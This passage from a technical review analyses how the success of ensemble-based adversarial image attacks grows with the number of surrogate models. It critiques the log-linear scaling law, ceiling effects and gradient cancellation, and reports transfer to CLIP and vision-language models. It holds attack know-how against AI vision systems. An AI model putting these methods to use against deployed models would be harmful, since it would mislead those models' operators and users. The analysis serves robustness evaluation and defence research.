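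Small differences in the table mean little, because a second run of the setting in the second row gave 82.4%, about a point lower. The comparison also used one pool of convolutional networks and ten steps, so the three-to-one ratio could change with more steps or more varied models.

For an attacker with limited hardware, a larger pool is the better choice. With seven of the eight techniques, using two models per step from the pool of 20 beat using four fixed models, even when Yang and colleagues counted the time needed to load new models at each step.

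They also varied the pool from 4 to 40 models while keeping four per step. Success rose throughout, but more slowly after 20 models, which they attribute to some saturation. Part of the slowdown follows from the design. Ten steps with four models each allow only 40 draws, some of which repeat. An attack uses about 18 distinct models on average from a pool of 20 and only about 26 from a pool of 40, so doubling the pool raises T by less than half. At 7.3 points per doubling of T, that would add about 4 points even if returns per doubling stayed the same. The experiment therefore can't show that surrogates beyond the 20th add less per doubling of T. Testing that would require more steps or more models per step as the pool grows.

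### From 16 to 64 CLIP encoders

In *X-Transfer Attacks*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment with larger pools. They attacked CLIP models, which learn from pictures and their captions. A CLIP model has one encoder for images and one for text, and it turns a picture and a matching caption into similar lists of numbers. It can then classify a picture by finding which of several phrases, such as "an image of a dog", has the numbers closest to the picture's.

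The researchers looked for a single pattern that would mislead the models when added to any picture, with a budget of 12/255. At each step, their attack, X-Transfer, scores every encoder in the pool and uses those with the highest scores:

$$\text{score}_i=R_i+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln n}{n_i}}$$

Here R_i is a running average of how well encoder i has resisted the pattern, n_i is how often the attack has chosen that encoder, and n is the total number of choices so far. The first term favours encoders that the pattern does not yet fool, and the second favours encoders that the attack has rarely chosen.

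The table gives averages over eight image sets and nine target encoders that are not in the pools. The figures for targeted attacks also average over ten chosen texts.

| Encoders in the pool | Encoders per step | Untargeted success | Targeted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 48.4% | |
| 16 | 4 | 69.2% | 75.8% |
| 32 | 8 | 73.6% | 79.7% |
| 64 | 16 | 75.6% | 80.4% |

Untargeted success rose by 5.2 points per doubling from one encoder to 16, then by 4.4 and 2.0 points over the next two doublings. The gain in targeted success fell from 3.9 points per doubling to 0.7. Success kept rising, but by less per doubling, whereas the log-linear law predicts a constant gain.

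The design should have favoured the larger pools, because the number of encoders per step rose with pool size and the pool of 64 included larger models than the other two. Neither change is likely to have caused the slowdown, but two other features could have.

One is the untargeted measure, the relative drop in accuracy, which has a limit below 100%. A model that guesses at random among ten classes is right 10% of the time, so if its accuracy started at 90%, the drop can't exceed about 89%. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the attack had already reached a drop of 86.6% with 16 encoders and ended at 87.6%.

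The pool of 32 also includes three pairs of encoders in which each pair appears to come from a single training run, saved after 31 and 32 passes through the data, so the pool holds fewer than 32 substantially different models.

The gain from each doubling also varied between image datasets. On SUN397, a collection of scenes, the first doubling added 13.4 points and the second 0.9. On STL10, which shows animals and vehicles, the first added 3.6 points and the second 6.7. Huang and colleagues used only one pool of each size, so some of this variation may come from the particular encoders they added.

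They also tried a visible patch instead of a faint pattern, and its success rose from 55.9% with 32 encoders to 96.0% with 64. But they penalised large patches less as the pool grew, halving the penalty between 32 and 64 encoders, so the rise isn't evidence of accelerating growth.

More surrogates do not help every attack. X-Transfer's selection method, used with the loss function of an earlier attack, ETU, reached 48.2% with a pool of 16, compared with 49.8% for ETU with one surrogate. That one surrogate was also among the nine target encoders, which may have inflated the single-model figure. But the same pool added more than 20 points with X-Transfer's own loss function, which pushes the encoding of the altered picture away from that of the original.

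The compute results agree with those for SEA. With the pool of 16 encoders, using one per step worked about as well as using all 16 and took 0.3 GPU-days instead of 8. The attacker can add the finished pattern to any number of pictures, so the compute per picture can become negligible.

### Choosing surrogates instead of adding them

X-Transfer chooses its encoders by score, but the scoring explains little of its success. With the pool of 16, choosing at random at each step gave a success rate of 66.9%, 2.3 points less than the scoring rule. Yang and colleagues' selection rule, which learns which models to favour, did slightly worse than random draws (83.0% compared with 83.5%). Once an attack rotates through a varied pool, the order in which it uses the models seems to matter little.

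The choice of models in the pool matters much more. Yang and colleagues compared ensembles of four ResNets, four VGGs, four DenseNets, four dual-path networks (another convolutional design) and a mixed set with one model from each family. The momentum attack's success rate across eight targets averaged 65.6% with the VGGs and 78.5% with the mixed set. Two of the targets, VGG-19 and DenseNet-121, had close relatives among the surrogates. On the other six, the VGGs averaged 55.2%, the DenseNets 69.9% and the mixed set 71.9%. Replacing four VGGs with four DenseNets therefore added nearly 15 points with no increase in ensemble size. At 8.9 points per doubling, an attacker would have to roughly triple the ensemble to gain as much. Mixing the families added only two more points, so avoiding a weak family mattered more than variety in this test.

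Variety among the surrogates matters more when the target's architecture is of a different kind from theirs. Yang and colleagues started with three convolutional surrogates and tried different kinds of model as the fourth. The table shows untargeted success on a convolutional target, DPN-131, and two transformers, DeiT-B and PiT-B.

| Surrogates | DPN-131 | DeiT-B | PiT-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three convolutional networks | 94.7% | 58.8% | 66.3% |
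| Plus ResNet-50 | 97.5% | 63.7% | 69.9% |
| Plus DenseNet-201 | 97.3% | 66.9% | 73.8% |
| Plus ViT-B (transformer) | 95.9% | 84.4% | 77.9% |
| Plus CaiT-S (transformer) | 96.1% | 93.8% | 84.0% |

Against DeiT-B, adding ResNet-50 as the fourth surrogate raised the success rate by 5 points, while adding CaiT-S raised it by 35. Growth curves that average over random choices of surrogate don't show this difference, so they can underestimate the success of an attacker who correctly guesses the target's architecture.

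*How to choose your best allies for a transferable attack?* finds that a transfer attack with a randomly picked surrogate can do far worse than a query attack, judged by how much each must change a picture. To address this, the paper proposes a method called FiT, which sends the target a few preliminary queries and uses the replies to pick the most promising surrogate. These queries put FiT outside the strict definition of a transfer attack.

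An attacker can also choose an ensemble without querying the target, by testing candidates on other surrogates that stand in for it. But there are 4,845 ways to choose four models from 20, and at 5.4 minutes for each test on 1,000 pictures, trying them all would take 18 days. Testing on fewer pictures would take much less time, but skipping the selection and using all 20 models would take about half an hour.

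The operator of a closed model has an easier task, because it can compare surrogates with the target directly. Cox and Bunzel (2025), in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, propose doing this with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures whether two networks treat the same pictures as alike. For each network, the operator records the activations that a set of pictures produces and builds a table of how similar every pair of pictures looks to that network. If K and L are the two tables, then

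$$\mathrm{CKA}(K,L)=\frac{\mathrm{HSIC}(K,L)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{HSIC}(K,K)\,\mathrm{HSIC}(L,L)}}$$

HSIC measures the statistical dependence between the two tables, and the denominator scales the result to between 0 and 1. A high score means that pictures with similar representations in one network also have similar representations in the other. Cox and Bunzel expect such networks to share more adversarial examples. They cite *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (Klause and Bunzel, 2025) as evidence that CKA scores help estimate the success of black-box attacks.

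Cox and Bunzel recommend using more than two surrogates, and preferably at least five, to test a model before release. At least one should be very similar to the target and at least one very different, so that the tests cover different kinds of weakness. They suggest cut-offs of 0.55 CKA or more for similar models and 0.35 or less for different ones, but say that operators should adjust these to their own field. Most convolutional networks score between 0.32 and 0.57, so the suggested cut-offs would exclude most candidates.

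This proposal has not been tested, and no result yet shows that surrogates chosen this way reveal more than the same number chosen at random. It also leaves open whether to attack with the surrogates separately or together. In the 2016 experiment by Liu and colleagues, four surrogates together succeeded far more often than the same four used separately. An operator who tested five well-chosen surrogates one at a time could therefore seriously underestimate what an attacker might achieve by combining them.

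## The log-linear law measured with up to 64 surrogates

The log-linear law comes from Liu et al. (2024), the most direct measurement of how transfer grows with the number of surrogates. They raised the ensemble size from one to 64 and ran every surrogate in the ensemble at every step, whereas Yang et al. and Huang et al. drew a few models at a time from a larger pool.

### The surrogates, the targets and the attack

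The pool holds 64 classifiers. Sixty-two come from Torchvision and timm, two free libraries of pretrained image models, and range from AlexNet (2012) to vision transformers. The other two are adversarially trained models from RobustBench, a public collection of defended models. Each ensemble is a random draw of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 models from the pool.

The seven target models include Swin transformers, ConvNeXt and ResNeXt. The researchers wanted well-known models that differ from the surrogates in architecture. ResNeXt only partly meets this aim, because it is a modification of ResNet and the surrogate pool contains ResNets.

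The test set is 100 images from a 2017 competition on adversarial attacks, resized to 224 × 224 pixels. Each targeted attack has a budget of 8/255 and aims at one of five labels: cat, car, ship, deer or bird. That makes 500 altered images for each ensemble size.

The attack, SSA-CWA, runs for 40 steps. It combines SSA, the altered-frequency method, with CWA, the common weakness attack from *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks*. CWA minimises an approximation of the average loss:

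$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(f_i(p_i),y\big)+\tfrac{1}{2}(x-p_i)^{\top}H_i\,(x-p_i)\Big]$$

Here p_i is the minimum of surrogate i's loss nearest to x, and H_i measures how sharply the loss curves around that point. The second term is small when x lies close to all these minima, or when the loss is nearly flat around them. A picture that meets either condition should still work on a model whose minimum lies slightly elsewhere. Liu and colleagues chose CWA because plain averaging stalls when many gradients conflict.

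They also compared SSA-CWA with a version that uses momentum in place of SSA, on two target labels and three target models. SSA raised average success from 53% to 67%. ResNet-50 was the easiest target, at 79% for cars and 77% for ships, while Swin-v2 and ConvNeXt ranged from 58% to 65%. This may be because ResNet-50 has the closest relatives in the pool.

An attack with SSA takes more computation than the number of models suggests. With 20 altered copies per step, as in the timings by Yang and colleagues, 40 steps with 64 models would need at least 51,200 gradient computations per picture, compared with 2,560 without copies.

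### What the law predicts

Liu and colleagues fitted their results with the log-linear law, ASR = α log T + C, where the success rate is a fraction between 0 and 1. Consider an invented target model for which C = 0.15 and each doubling adds 0.08. With natural logarithms, that corresponds to α ≈ 0.115. Going from one surrogate to 64 takes six doublings, so

$$\text{ASR}(64)=0.15+6\times 0.08=0.63$$

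The first 63 added models would raise success by 48 points. Reaching 100% would take another 37 points, or about 4.6 more doublings, which means adding about 1,500 models for a total of roughly 1,600.

According to Liu and colleagues, C varies with the attack's settings, the models' architectures and the target label. They claim that α, for a given target label, depends only on the target model's architecture. Two Swin transformers with different settings would then have parallel growth curves. If this is right, the operator of a closed model could measure α on a public model with the same architecture, and would need to test its own model only to find C.

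The claim that α depends only on architecture can't hold for every version of the attack. With a perturbation budget of zero, the image never changes, so success stays at zero for any number of surrogates and α must be zero. At best, α depends only on architecture once the attack is fixed.

Seven points also give only a rough estimate of α. If each measured success rate is off by about 5 percentage points, the fitted gain per doubling has a standard error of about 0.9 points, and the difference between two fitted gains has a standard error of about 1.3 points. Two target models with true gains of 8 and 10 points per doubling would often be hard to tell apart. The data could therefore support the claim that slopes within a family are similar, but it would be hard to show from them that the slopes are equal.

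The law also needs an upper limit, since a logarithm grows forever and a success rate can't pass 100%. Liu and colleagues therefore restrict it to success rates below a "converging threshold". This is reasonable, but anyone testing the law should fix the threshold beforehand. Otherwise they could attribute any flattening to it, and no result could count against the law. The ceiling also makes some measurements uninformative. A target that starts at 40% and gains 12 points per doubling would reach 100% with 32 surrogates, so its last point, at 64, would contain no information about the slope.

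### How well a straight line fits

Liu and colleagues report the mean squared error of their fitted curves, averaged over all the target models. This is the average squared vertical distance between the measured points and the curve, and its square root gives the size of a typical error. They report it for both the success rate and the loss, which usually lies between 0 and 10.

| Target label | Squared error, success | Typical miss, success | Squared error, loss | Typical miss, loss |
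|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.0040 | 6.3 points | 0.34 | 0.58 |
| Car | 0.0040 | 6.3 points | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| Ship | 0.0038 | 6.2 points | 0.46 | 0.68 |
| Deer | 0.0025 | 5.0 points | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| Bird | 0.0023 | 4.8 points | 0.27 | 0.52 |

An error of 0.0023 corresponds to a miss of about 5 percentage points, which looks less impressive than the raw number. Liu and colleagues treat the small errors as quantitative support for the law. A miss of this size is still roughly what one would expect if the law were exactly true, because the sampling error with 100 pictures is about 5 points near 50% success and 4 points near 20%.

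That comparison is only approximate. If the same 100 pictures are used at every ensemble size, an unusually easy set raises the whole curve, so the points scatter around the line less than they would with independent samples. Fitting two constants to seven points also pulls the line towards the data and makes the misses look too small. Correcting for this would raise them to between 5.7 and 7.5 percentage points. Some of the scatter therefore probably has a source other than the choice of pictures, most likely the random choice of surrogates, especially at small T, where one draw might pick AlexNet and another a transformer.

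Whether misses of this size matter depends on how steep the curve is. At 8 points per doubling, the seven success rates on the line have a standard deviation of 16 points, so misses of 6 points leave a clear upward trend. At 2 points per doubling, the standard deviation is 4 points, and the same misses would nearly hide the trend. A nearly flat curve can have a very low squared error while giving almost no evidence of growth.

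The upward trend is much easier to establish than the exact shape of the curve. The next table compares the invented straight line above with an invented curve that flattens. On the second curve, the first doubling adds 10 points and each later doubling adds 0.8 points less than the one before, so the sixth adds 6 points.

| Surrogates | Straight line | Bending curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 15% |
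| 2 | 23% | 25% |
| 4 | 31% | 34.2% |
| 8 | 39% | 42.6% |
| 16 | 47% | 50.2% |
| 32 | 55% | 57% |
| 64 | 63% | 63% |
| 1,024 | 95% | 79% |

The two curves differ by at most 3.6 percentage points within the measured range, but by 16 at 1,024 surrogates. If the bending curve were the true one, a straight line fitted to its first seven points would miss by at most 2 percentage points, and the bend would add only about 0.0002 to the mean squared error. The errors that Liu and colleagues report are more than ten times as large, so their results can't rule out such a bend.

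A direct test for curvature would also be unlikely to detect the bend in a single growth curve. If seven measurements have independent errors of 5 points, the estimated change in gain from one doubling to the next has a standard error of about 1.1 points, which is larger than the 0.8-point change in the example. Seven targets and five labels give 35 curves, which would be enough to detect the bend if they were independent. But the same altered picture can be tested on all seven targets, so an unlucky draw of surrogates would affect all seven results. If only the five labels counted as independent, the standard error would be about 0.5 points, and the bend would still be less than two standard errors from zero.

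The direction of the misses would be more informative than their size, but squaring the misses removes their direction. If growth is slowing, the measured points should lie below the fitted line at both ends and above it in the middle.

The single-surrogate point affects predictions particularly strongly. Suppose the invented straight line is correct, but the one model drawn at T = 1 is poor and gives a success rate of 5% instead of 15%. Refitting all seven points would raise the estimated gain from 8 to 9.1 points per doubling and lower the number of models needed for 100% from about 1,600 to about 940. A lucky draw that gave 25% would instead raise the number of models needed to about 3,100. Averaging over many random draws would largely remove this problem for small ensembles, but not at T = 64, where the pool allows only one ensemble.

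### Does the loss fall exponentially?

Liu and colleagues write that the loss on the target models decreases exponentially with T, and in their conclusion they describe the success rate as exponential too. But the success rate in their formula is log-linear, which implies very different returns from adding surrogates.

A log-linear fall lowers the loss by the same amount each time the ensemble doubles, while an exponential fall removes the same proportion of the remaining loss with each added model. The invented curves below both start at a loss of 8 and fall by 1 when the second model is added.

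| Surrogates | Log-linear fall | Exponential fall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 6 | 5.4 |
| 8 | 5 | 3.1 |
| 16 | 4 | 1.1 |
| 32 | 3 | 0.13 |
| 64 | 2 | 0.002 |

On the log-linear curve, going from 32 to 64 models lowers the loss as much as going from one to two, whereas on the exponential curve the first 16 models produce nearly all of the reduction and the last 32 add almost nothing.

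Only the log-linear description fits the rest of the study. Liu and colleagues observe a strong symmetry between loss and success rate, with one rising as the other falls to match. If success rises by a constant amount each time the number of surrogates doubles, a loss that mirrors it must fall by a constant amount too. The word "exponentially" may come from reading the relation in reverse, since the number of surrogates must grow exponentially for the loss to fall steadily.

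Liu and colleagues describe the exponential decrease as much tighter than the bounds in earlier work, but this advantage disappears if the decrease is really log-linear. A log-linear decrease also doesn't match the convergence theorem in their own paper, where the gap to the lowest possible loss shrinks like 1/T.

The log-linear fall can't continue indefinitely either. The loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the target model gives to the chosen label, and it can't go below zero. In the example, the log-linear curve reaches zero at 256 surrogates, so the loss would have to flatten before then.

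Still, the loss is a useful second measure because it captures progress that the success rate misses. If added surrogates raise the probability of "cat" from 1% to 20%, the loss falls from 4.6 to 1.6, but the attack still fails if the target model assigns "dog" a higher probability. The loss could therefore reveal growth on targets where the success rate stays near zero. It doesn't independently confirm the law, since both measures come from the same pictures, surrogates and targets.

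### Untargeted attacks at a quarter of the budget

For untargeted attacks, Liu and colleagues kept the main set-up but used a smaller budget of 2/255 and only three target models. The success rate again rose roughly linearly with log T.

The reduced budget is a sensible way to keep success below 100% so that its growth can be measured. But in reducing it, the experimenters also chose conditions under which a straight line could appear. Any success rate that rises from near zero to near 100% must form an S-shaped curve when plotted against log T, flat at both ends and steeper in the middle, where it looks almost straight.

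To see how closely the two can agree, take an S-shaped curve that also passes through 15% at one surrogate and 63% at 64. For example, let the logarithm of the odds of success rise by an equal amount with each doubling:

$$\log\frac{S}{1-S}=a+b\log T$$

Between those two points, this curve is never more than about 3.8 percentage points below the straight line. At 1,600 surrogates, the straight line reaches 100%, while the S-shaped curve is still at 91%. Unlike the log-linear law, the S-shaped curve can never give a success rate below 0% or above 100%, so it would be a natural alternative to fit to the same measurements.

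The choice of budget also limits the practical relevance of the untargeted result. An attacker who needs only some wrong label and can change each pixel by 8/255 gains little from 64 models, because success is already close to 100% with far fewer. Large ensembles matter more for an attacker who must keep the change extremely small or obtain one particular label.

The researchers also tried other attack methods, with "cat" as the target label and the results averaged over all the targets. The straight-line trend appeared with CWA and SVRE, another method that reduces the variance between the surrogates' gradients. With the momentum attack, success also rose with ensemble size but stayed lower. The law therefore holds for certain attack methods at suitable budgets, and one method's curve doesn't show how much another will gain from the same models.

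### Defended models

Liu and colleagues tested two kinds of defence, adversarial training (AT) and DiffPure. DiffPure leaves the classifier unchanged and cleans the picture before it is classified. It adds random noise, then uses a diffusion model, a kind of image generator, to remove the noise and, ideally, the attacker's changes with it.

In the introduction to an earlier version of their paper, Liu and colleagues say that the attacks lose effectiveness on adversarially trained models. In the conclusion of a later version, they list AT and DiffPure among the defended models on which they verified the law. Both statements can be true, because the law places no lower limit on the slope α. If success against a defended model rose from 1% to 7% over six doublings of the number of surrogates, the growth would be log-linear, but the defence would still stop 93% of the attacks. The slope and the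 final success rate matter more to an operator than whether the growth is log-linear.

The make-up of the pool probably contributes to the weak results. Only two of the 64 surrogates are adversarially trained. Doubling the number of ordinary classifiers adds little information about how a defended model processes images, much as adding a convolutional network helped less than adding a transformer when Yang and colleagues attacked transformers. A pool with 32 defended surrogates might give a much steeper curve against defended targets, but the main experiment can't test this.

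Liu and colleagues use the attack's weakness against defended models to explain why large ensembles work. In their view, ordinary classifiers rely on a shared set of image features, and a larger ensemble captures more of them. Adversarial training makes a model rely on different features, so the attack is less effective. They support this with enlarged images of the perturbations, which look like noise with few surrogates but begin to resemble the target object as the ensemble grows.

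The pictures are suggestive, but this part of the evidence rests on judging resemblance by eye. Liu and colleagues propose that large ensembles move a picture towards the robust features of the target class, meaning the features that survive small changes to the pixels. Adversarially trained models rely mainly on robust features, so if large ensembles supplied them, these models should become easier to fool, yet they remain resistant. This may be because a budget of 8/255 allows a faint outline of a ship but not one strong enough to outweigh the original object. Repeating the tests on defended models at several budgets would help to check this.

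Liu and colleagues point out that at perturbation budgets of about 16/255 and above, the original picture has less influence and the attack becomes a form of image generation. A model that classifies the result as a ship may then be responding to something a person could also recognise as a ship. Counting that as an error would overstate the model's weakness.

### Open vision-language models

To test whether the law extends beyond classifiers, Liu and colleagues showed the adversarial images made with their classifier ensembles to three open vision-language models: LLaVA-v1.5-7b, DeepSeek-VL-7b and Phi-3-vision. These models produce a description instead of a label, so GPT-4 judged whether the description mentioned the target object.

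The researchers report that attack success still grew with ensemble size, and that the pictures frequently led these vision-language models to describe the chosen object. This happened even though the attack used no text and optimised the pictures only against classifiers trained to choose from a fixed list of labels.

A second experiment used 12 CLIP image encoders instead of the classifiers. The attacker picks a photograph of the target object and alters the original picture until the encoders give it nearly the same representation as that photograph. The table shows how often three open models mentioned the target object in their descriptions. The first two columns of results are averages over the five target objects.

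| Target model | ε = 8/255 | ε = 16/255 | Cat only, 8/255 | Car only, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 90B | 38% | 79% | 48% | 21% |
| Pixtral Large | 39% | 78% | 49% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-VL 7B | 44% | 84% | 54% | 17% |

Doubling the budget added about 40 points for each model. In the invented example, where each doubling of the number of surrogates adds 8 points, an attacker would need 32 times as many surrogates for the same gain. Success rates were more than twice as high for cats as for cars on all three models. This agrees with the claim that C varies with the target label, although results from a single ensemble size can't show whether α varies too.

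The scoring is more lenient than for a classifier. A description that mentions both the original object and a cat would count as a success for "cat". A picture that already contained a bird would count as a success for "bird" unless the researchers had excluded it. Both problems raise the measured success rates. If they are equally common at every ensemble size, they mainly affect C.

Liu and colleagues report that success also kept scaling with the number of CLIP encoders, but they stopped at 12. Huang and colleagues tested larger pools, and their targeted gain fell from 3.9 to 0.7 points per doubling as the pool grew from 16 encoders to 64. The attacks also differ, since Huang and colleagues sought one pattern that would work on any picture. The growth up to 12 encoders is therefore weak evidence about what happens at 64.

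### Revisions and independent tests

Liu and colleagues posted the paper in November 2024 and revised it in May and June 2025. An earlier abstract mentions standard classifiers and multimodal models, including GPT-4o. They added "diverse defended models" to the abstract in the June revision, along with a claim of over 90% success on GPT-4o.

That abstract states the main finding as "using more surrogate models enhances adversarial transferability", which is a weaker claim than the log-linear law. It would be true of any rising curve, including one about to level off, and earlier studies with smaller ensembles already support it up to about 20 models. Under the law, each doubling of the number of surrogates also brings the same gain, but the fitting errors provide much less support for that.

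No other group appears to have published a replication of the 64-model experiment. The nearest independent work is *TransferBench* (2025), which benchmarks ensemble-based transfer attacks in 17 settings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The settings combine different surrogates and targets, including some defended targets. Existing attacks failed to generalise to the harder settings. The benchmark does not test the log-linear law, but its results are a reason not to assume that a slope measured on seven ordinary classifiers would hold for an unfamiliar target.

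*TransferBench* also compared attacks that use queries to refine their images with simpler attacks that don't. Refining with queries brought little or no benefit, contrary to earlier claims. This is hard to reconcile with the 42 points that BASES gained from queries on VGG-19. If the benchmark is right, pure transfer accounts for more of the threat than earlier results suggested, so it matters more how its success grows with the number of surrogates.

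A stricter test of that shape could use 1,000 pictures instead of 100 and still stop at 64 surrogates. If the experimenters averaged over enough random ensembles to remove most of the variation between draws, they could use seven ensemble sizes to estimate the change in gain from one doubling to the next with a standard error of about 0.35 points. They could then probably detect a gain that falls by 0.8 points with each doubling, as in the invented bending curve.

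## Why the gains stop: ceilings, stalled optimisation and models too alike

Doubling the number of surrogate models can leave an attack's success rate almost unchanged for any of four reasons. The target may already misclassify nearly every adversarial image. The surrogates' gradients may cancel, so that the attack no longer finds images that work well even against its own ensemble. The new surrogates may be too similar to the old ones. The target may also rely on image features that none of the surrogates uses.

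For the operator of a closed model, a ceiling is the worst reason for a flat curve, because it means attacks already succeed almost every time. The other causes protect the model only temporarily. An attacker can overcome cancelling gradients with a better algorithm, and can replace surrogates that repeat one another or don't share the target's features with more suitable ones. An evaluator who sees a flat curve therefore needs to know the cause, and a few extra measurements can usually narrow it down.

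| Cause of the flat curve | What to look for | What should bring growth back |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | Success on the target near 100% | A targeted attack or a smaller budget |
| Cancelling gradients | Success on the surrogates themselves falls as T grows | An algorithm that reduces the conflict |
| Repeated surrogates | The picture already fools a new surrogate before it joins | Surrogates of other kinds |
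| Unshared features | The picture fools new surrogates once they join, but still not the target | A surrogate built or trained like the target |

It makes sense to check success on the surrogates first, because this requires no access to the target. Several causes can act together. For example, the models in a pool of convolutional networks can be similar to each other and also unlike a transformer target.

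### Ceilings, and how to see past them

Gains in percentage points shrink as the success rate nears 100%, even when an attack is still improving quickly. The odds of success (successes divided by failures) don't have this problem, and they rise steadily along the S-shaped curve. The table shows both measures for the momentum attack by Yang and colleagues as the number of surrogates rises from four fixed models to all 20.

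| Target model | Four surrogates | All 20 | Gain in points | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v4 | 89.7% | 99.3% | 9.6 | 16 |
| ResNet-v2-152 | 91.2% | 98.9% | 7.7 | 8.7 |
| ViT-B (transformer) | 54.7% | 85.5% | 30.8 | 4.9 |
| Swin-B (transformer) | 52.0% | 87.4% | 35.4 | 6.4 |

Attack success rose by three to four times as many percentage points against the transformers as against the convolutional networks, but the odds of success grew by a larger factor against the convolutional networks. The rise on Inception-v4 was therefore small because success there was already 89.7%, and the added surrogates were still very useful against it. The factor of 16 by which its odds grew is imprecise, because only seven of 1,000 pictures still failed and three more failures would reduce it to 11.

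The average success rate can also level off because some targets are already near 100%. With 20 surrogates, the success rate was above 95% on five of the eight targets. Even perfect success on those five would raise the average by only 1.3 points, while the rate on each of the other three could still rise by 13 to 17 points. An evaluator should therefore plot each target separately before concluding that an ensemble has stopped improving.

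*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) argues that the usual protocol, an untargeted attack at 16/255, can overestimate genuine transfer, partly because a convenient choice of surrogate already produces high success under such lenient conditions. Its researchers add a targeted test at the same budget as a control, which is a clean way to remove a ceiling because the permitted change to the picture stays the same. They also run a targeted test at 4/255, which they describe as overly strict. Tests that are too hard create the opposite problem, a floor, where the curve looks flat even if success triples from 0.5% to 1.5%.

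### When the averaged gradients cancel

In a 2024 study, Liu and colleagues measured the size of the averaged gradient after ten steps for ensembles of one to 30 surrogates. With the plain momentum attack, the models' gradients conflicted more as surrogates were added, until their average was close to zero. Liu and colleagues call this complete stagnation and report that CWA and SVRE avoid it. They conjecture that the gradients of ordinarily trained models point in largely random directions, so they nearly cancel out when many are averaged.

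Random directions can't fully account for the collapse. If T gradients each have length 1 and the average cosine similarity between them is ρ, the length of their average is

$$\|\bar g\|=\sqrt{\frac{1+(T-1)\rho}{T}}$$

When the surrogates' gradients are unrelated (ρ = 0), their average has 0.5 of the original length with four models and 0.18 with 30. The average gets close to zero only if the gradients oppose one another or each one has become small. Small individual gradients can be a sign of success, since a surrogate's loss flattens once the model gives the chosen label a probability near 1. A small gradient therefore means that the attack has stalled if the loss on the surrogates is high, and that it has nearly finished if the loss is low.

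The gradient's length also matters less to the momentum attack than one might expect, because each step uses only the gradient's sign. Cancellation weakens the attack when the remaining direction is close to arbitrary, because a pixel then moves up at one step and down at the next.

Success rates keep rising as models are added, but more slowly. In the 2024 tests, the momentum attack still gained from larger ensembles, though it trailed CWA and SVRE. In the untargeted tests by Yang and colleagues, averaging all 20 models at every step beat drawing four at a time. If cancellation had severely weakened the attack by T = 20, the larger average should have done worse. Targeted attacks may suffer more from cancellation, because the image has to reach one particular region rather than just leave its own.

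With only four fixed surrogates, Yang and colleagues measured 79.8% success for SVRE and 72.6% for plain momentum, although SVRE took 37 minutes instead of about five. SVRE is therefore the stronger method even for small ensembles, so its higher success doesn't prove that plain averaging had stalled. Cancellation would widen the gap between the two methods as models are added.

### The effective number of surrogates

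Think of each surrogate as a noisy guide to how other models will respond to a change in the picture. Averaging removes errors that are peculiar to single surrogates, but it can't remove an error that they share. If the errors have equal variance and an average correlation of ρ, then T surrogates give an average only as precise as that of a smaller number of independent ones:

$$T_{\text{eff}}=\frac{T}{1+(T-1)\rho}$$

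This is the effective number of surrogates. As T grows, it approaches 1/ρ and never passes it.

| Surrogates T | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.006 | ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 3.9 | 3.1 |
| 20 | 20 | 18.0 | 6.9 |
| 64 | 64 | 46.4 | 8.8 |
| Limit | none | 167 | 10 |

A correlation of 0.1 between surrogates makes 64 of them equivalent to fewer than nine independent ones. If success rises by 8 points each time this effective number doubles, going from 4 to 20 independent surrogates would add 18.6 points, and going from 20 to 64 would add another 13.4. With ρ = 0.1, the same steps would add only 9.3 and 2.8 points. A plot of success against the actual number of surrogates would therefore flatten soon after 20, even though success was exactly logarithmic in the effective number.

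The measured gradients seem to rule out repetition among surrogates as the explanation. Yang and colleagues found an average cosine similarity of 0.0062 among three surrogates and 0.0055 among four. Used as ρ, these values put the limit at 161 and 182 effective surrogates, and 20 models would count as about 18. So little repetition could hardly slow an attack at 20 models. Repetition would also be hard to reconcile with cancellation, which occurs when gradients have little in common.

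But gradient similarity is probably the wrong value to use for ρ, the correlation between surrogates. In the same experiment, Yang and colleagues also compared the averaged gradients at consecutive steps. When the attack used the same three models throughout, the similarity was only 0.0023, although each pixel had moved by no more than 1.6/255 between steps. If gradient similarity were the right measure, the same three models would count as almost entirely new after a single step. The gradient at a single image mostly reflects fine local variation, and two networks can differ in all of that variation and still make the same mistakes.

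The formula also ignores whether the target shares what the surrogates have in common. If all the models, including the target, had identical gradients, ρ and the effective number of surrogates would both be 1, but one surrogate would be enough for perfect transfer. Only errors that the surrogates share with one another but not with the target limit the attack. The relevant ρ therefore depends on the target, so a pool of surrogates has no single effective size.

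One way an evaluator could look for errors that surrogates share is to make adversarial images on part of the pool and record which of the remaining models each image fools. The evaluator would then set aside the images that fool nearly every model. If some surrogates are still fooled by the same images and the target isn't, those surrogates share errors that averaging won't remove.

Similar gradients are only one condition for transfer. *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (2025) reviews research in which transfer also depended on the models' architecture and capacity, and on how smoothly the loss varies around the image. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) traces the original evidence for gradient similarity to a narrow test, a single-step attack on simple undefended networks that classified handwritten digits.

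The gains slow near 20 surrogates. When a pool of 40 supplies four models for each of ten steps, the limited number of draws explains part of the slowing. But Yang and colleagues also saw some saturation when they increased the ensemble to 20 and ran every model at every step. The most obvious cause there is that success on five of the eight targets had reached a ceiling. The other three targets were two transformers and a defended model, while all 20 surrogates were convolutional networks. The slowing may therefore owe more to ceilings and mismatched targets than to similarity among the surrogates, although the related networks in the pool surely duplicate one another to some degree.

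### Checkpoints of one training run

If similarity between models limits an ensemble, the effect should be clearest when all the models are versions of one network. LGV (large geometric vicinity) builds such an ensemble by sampling versions of a network while training it further at a high learning rate.

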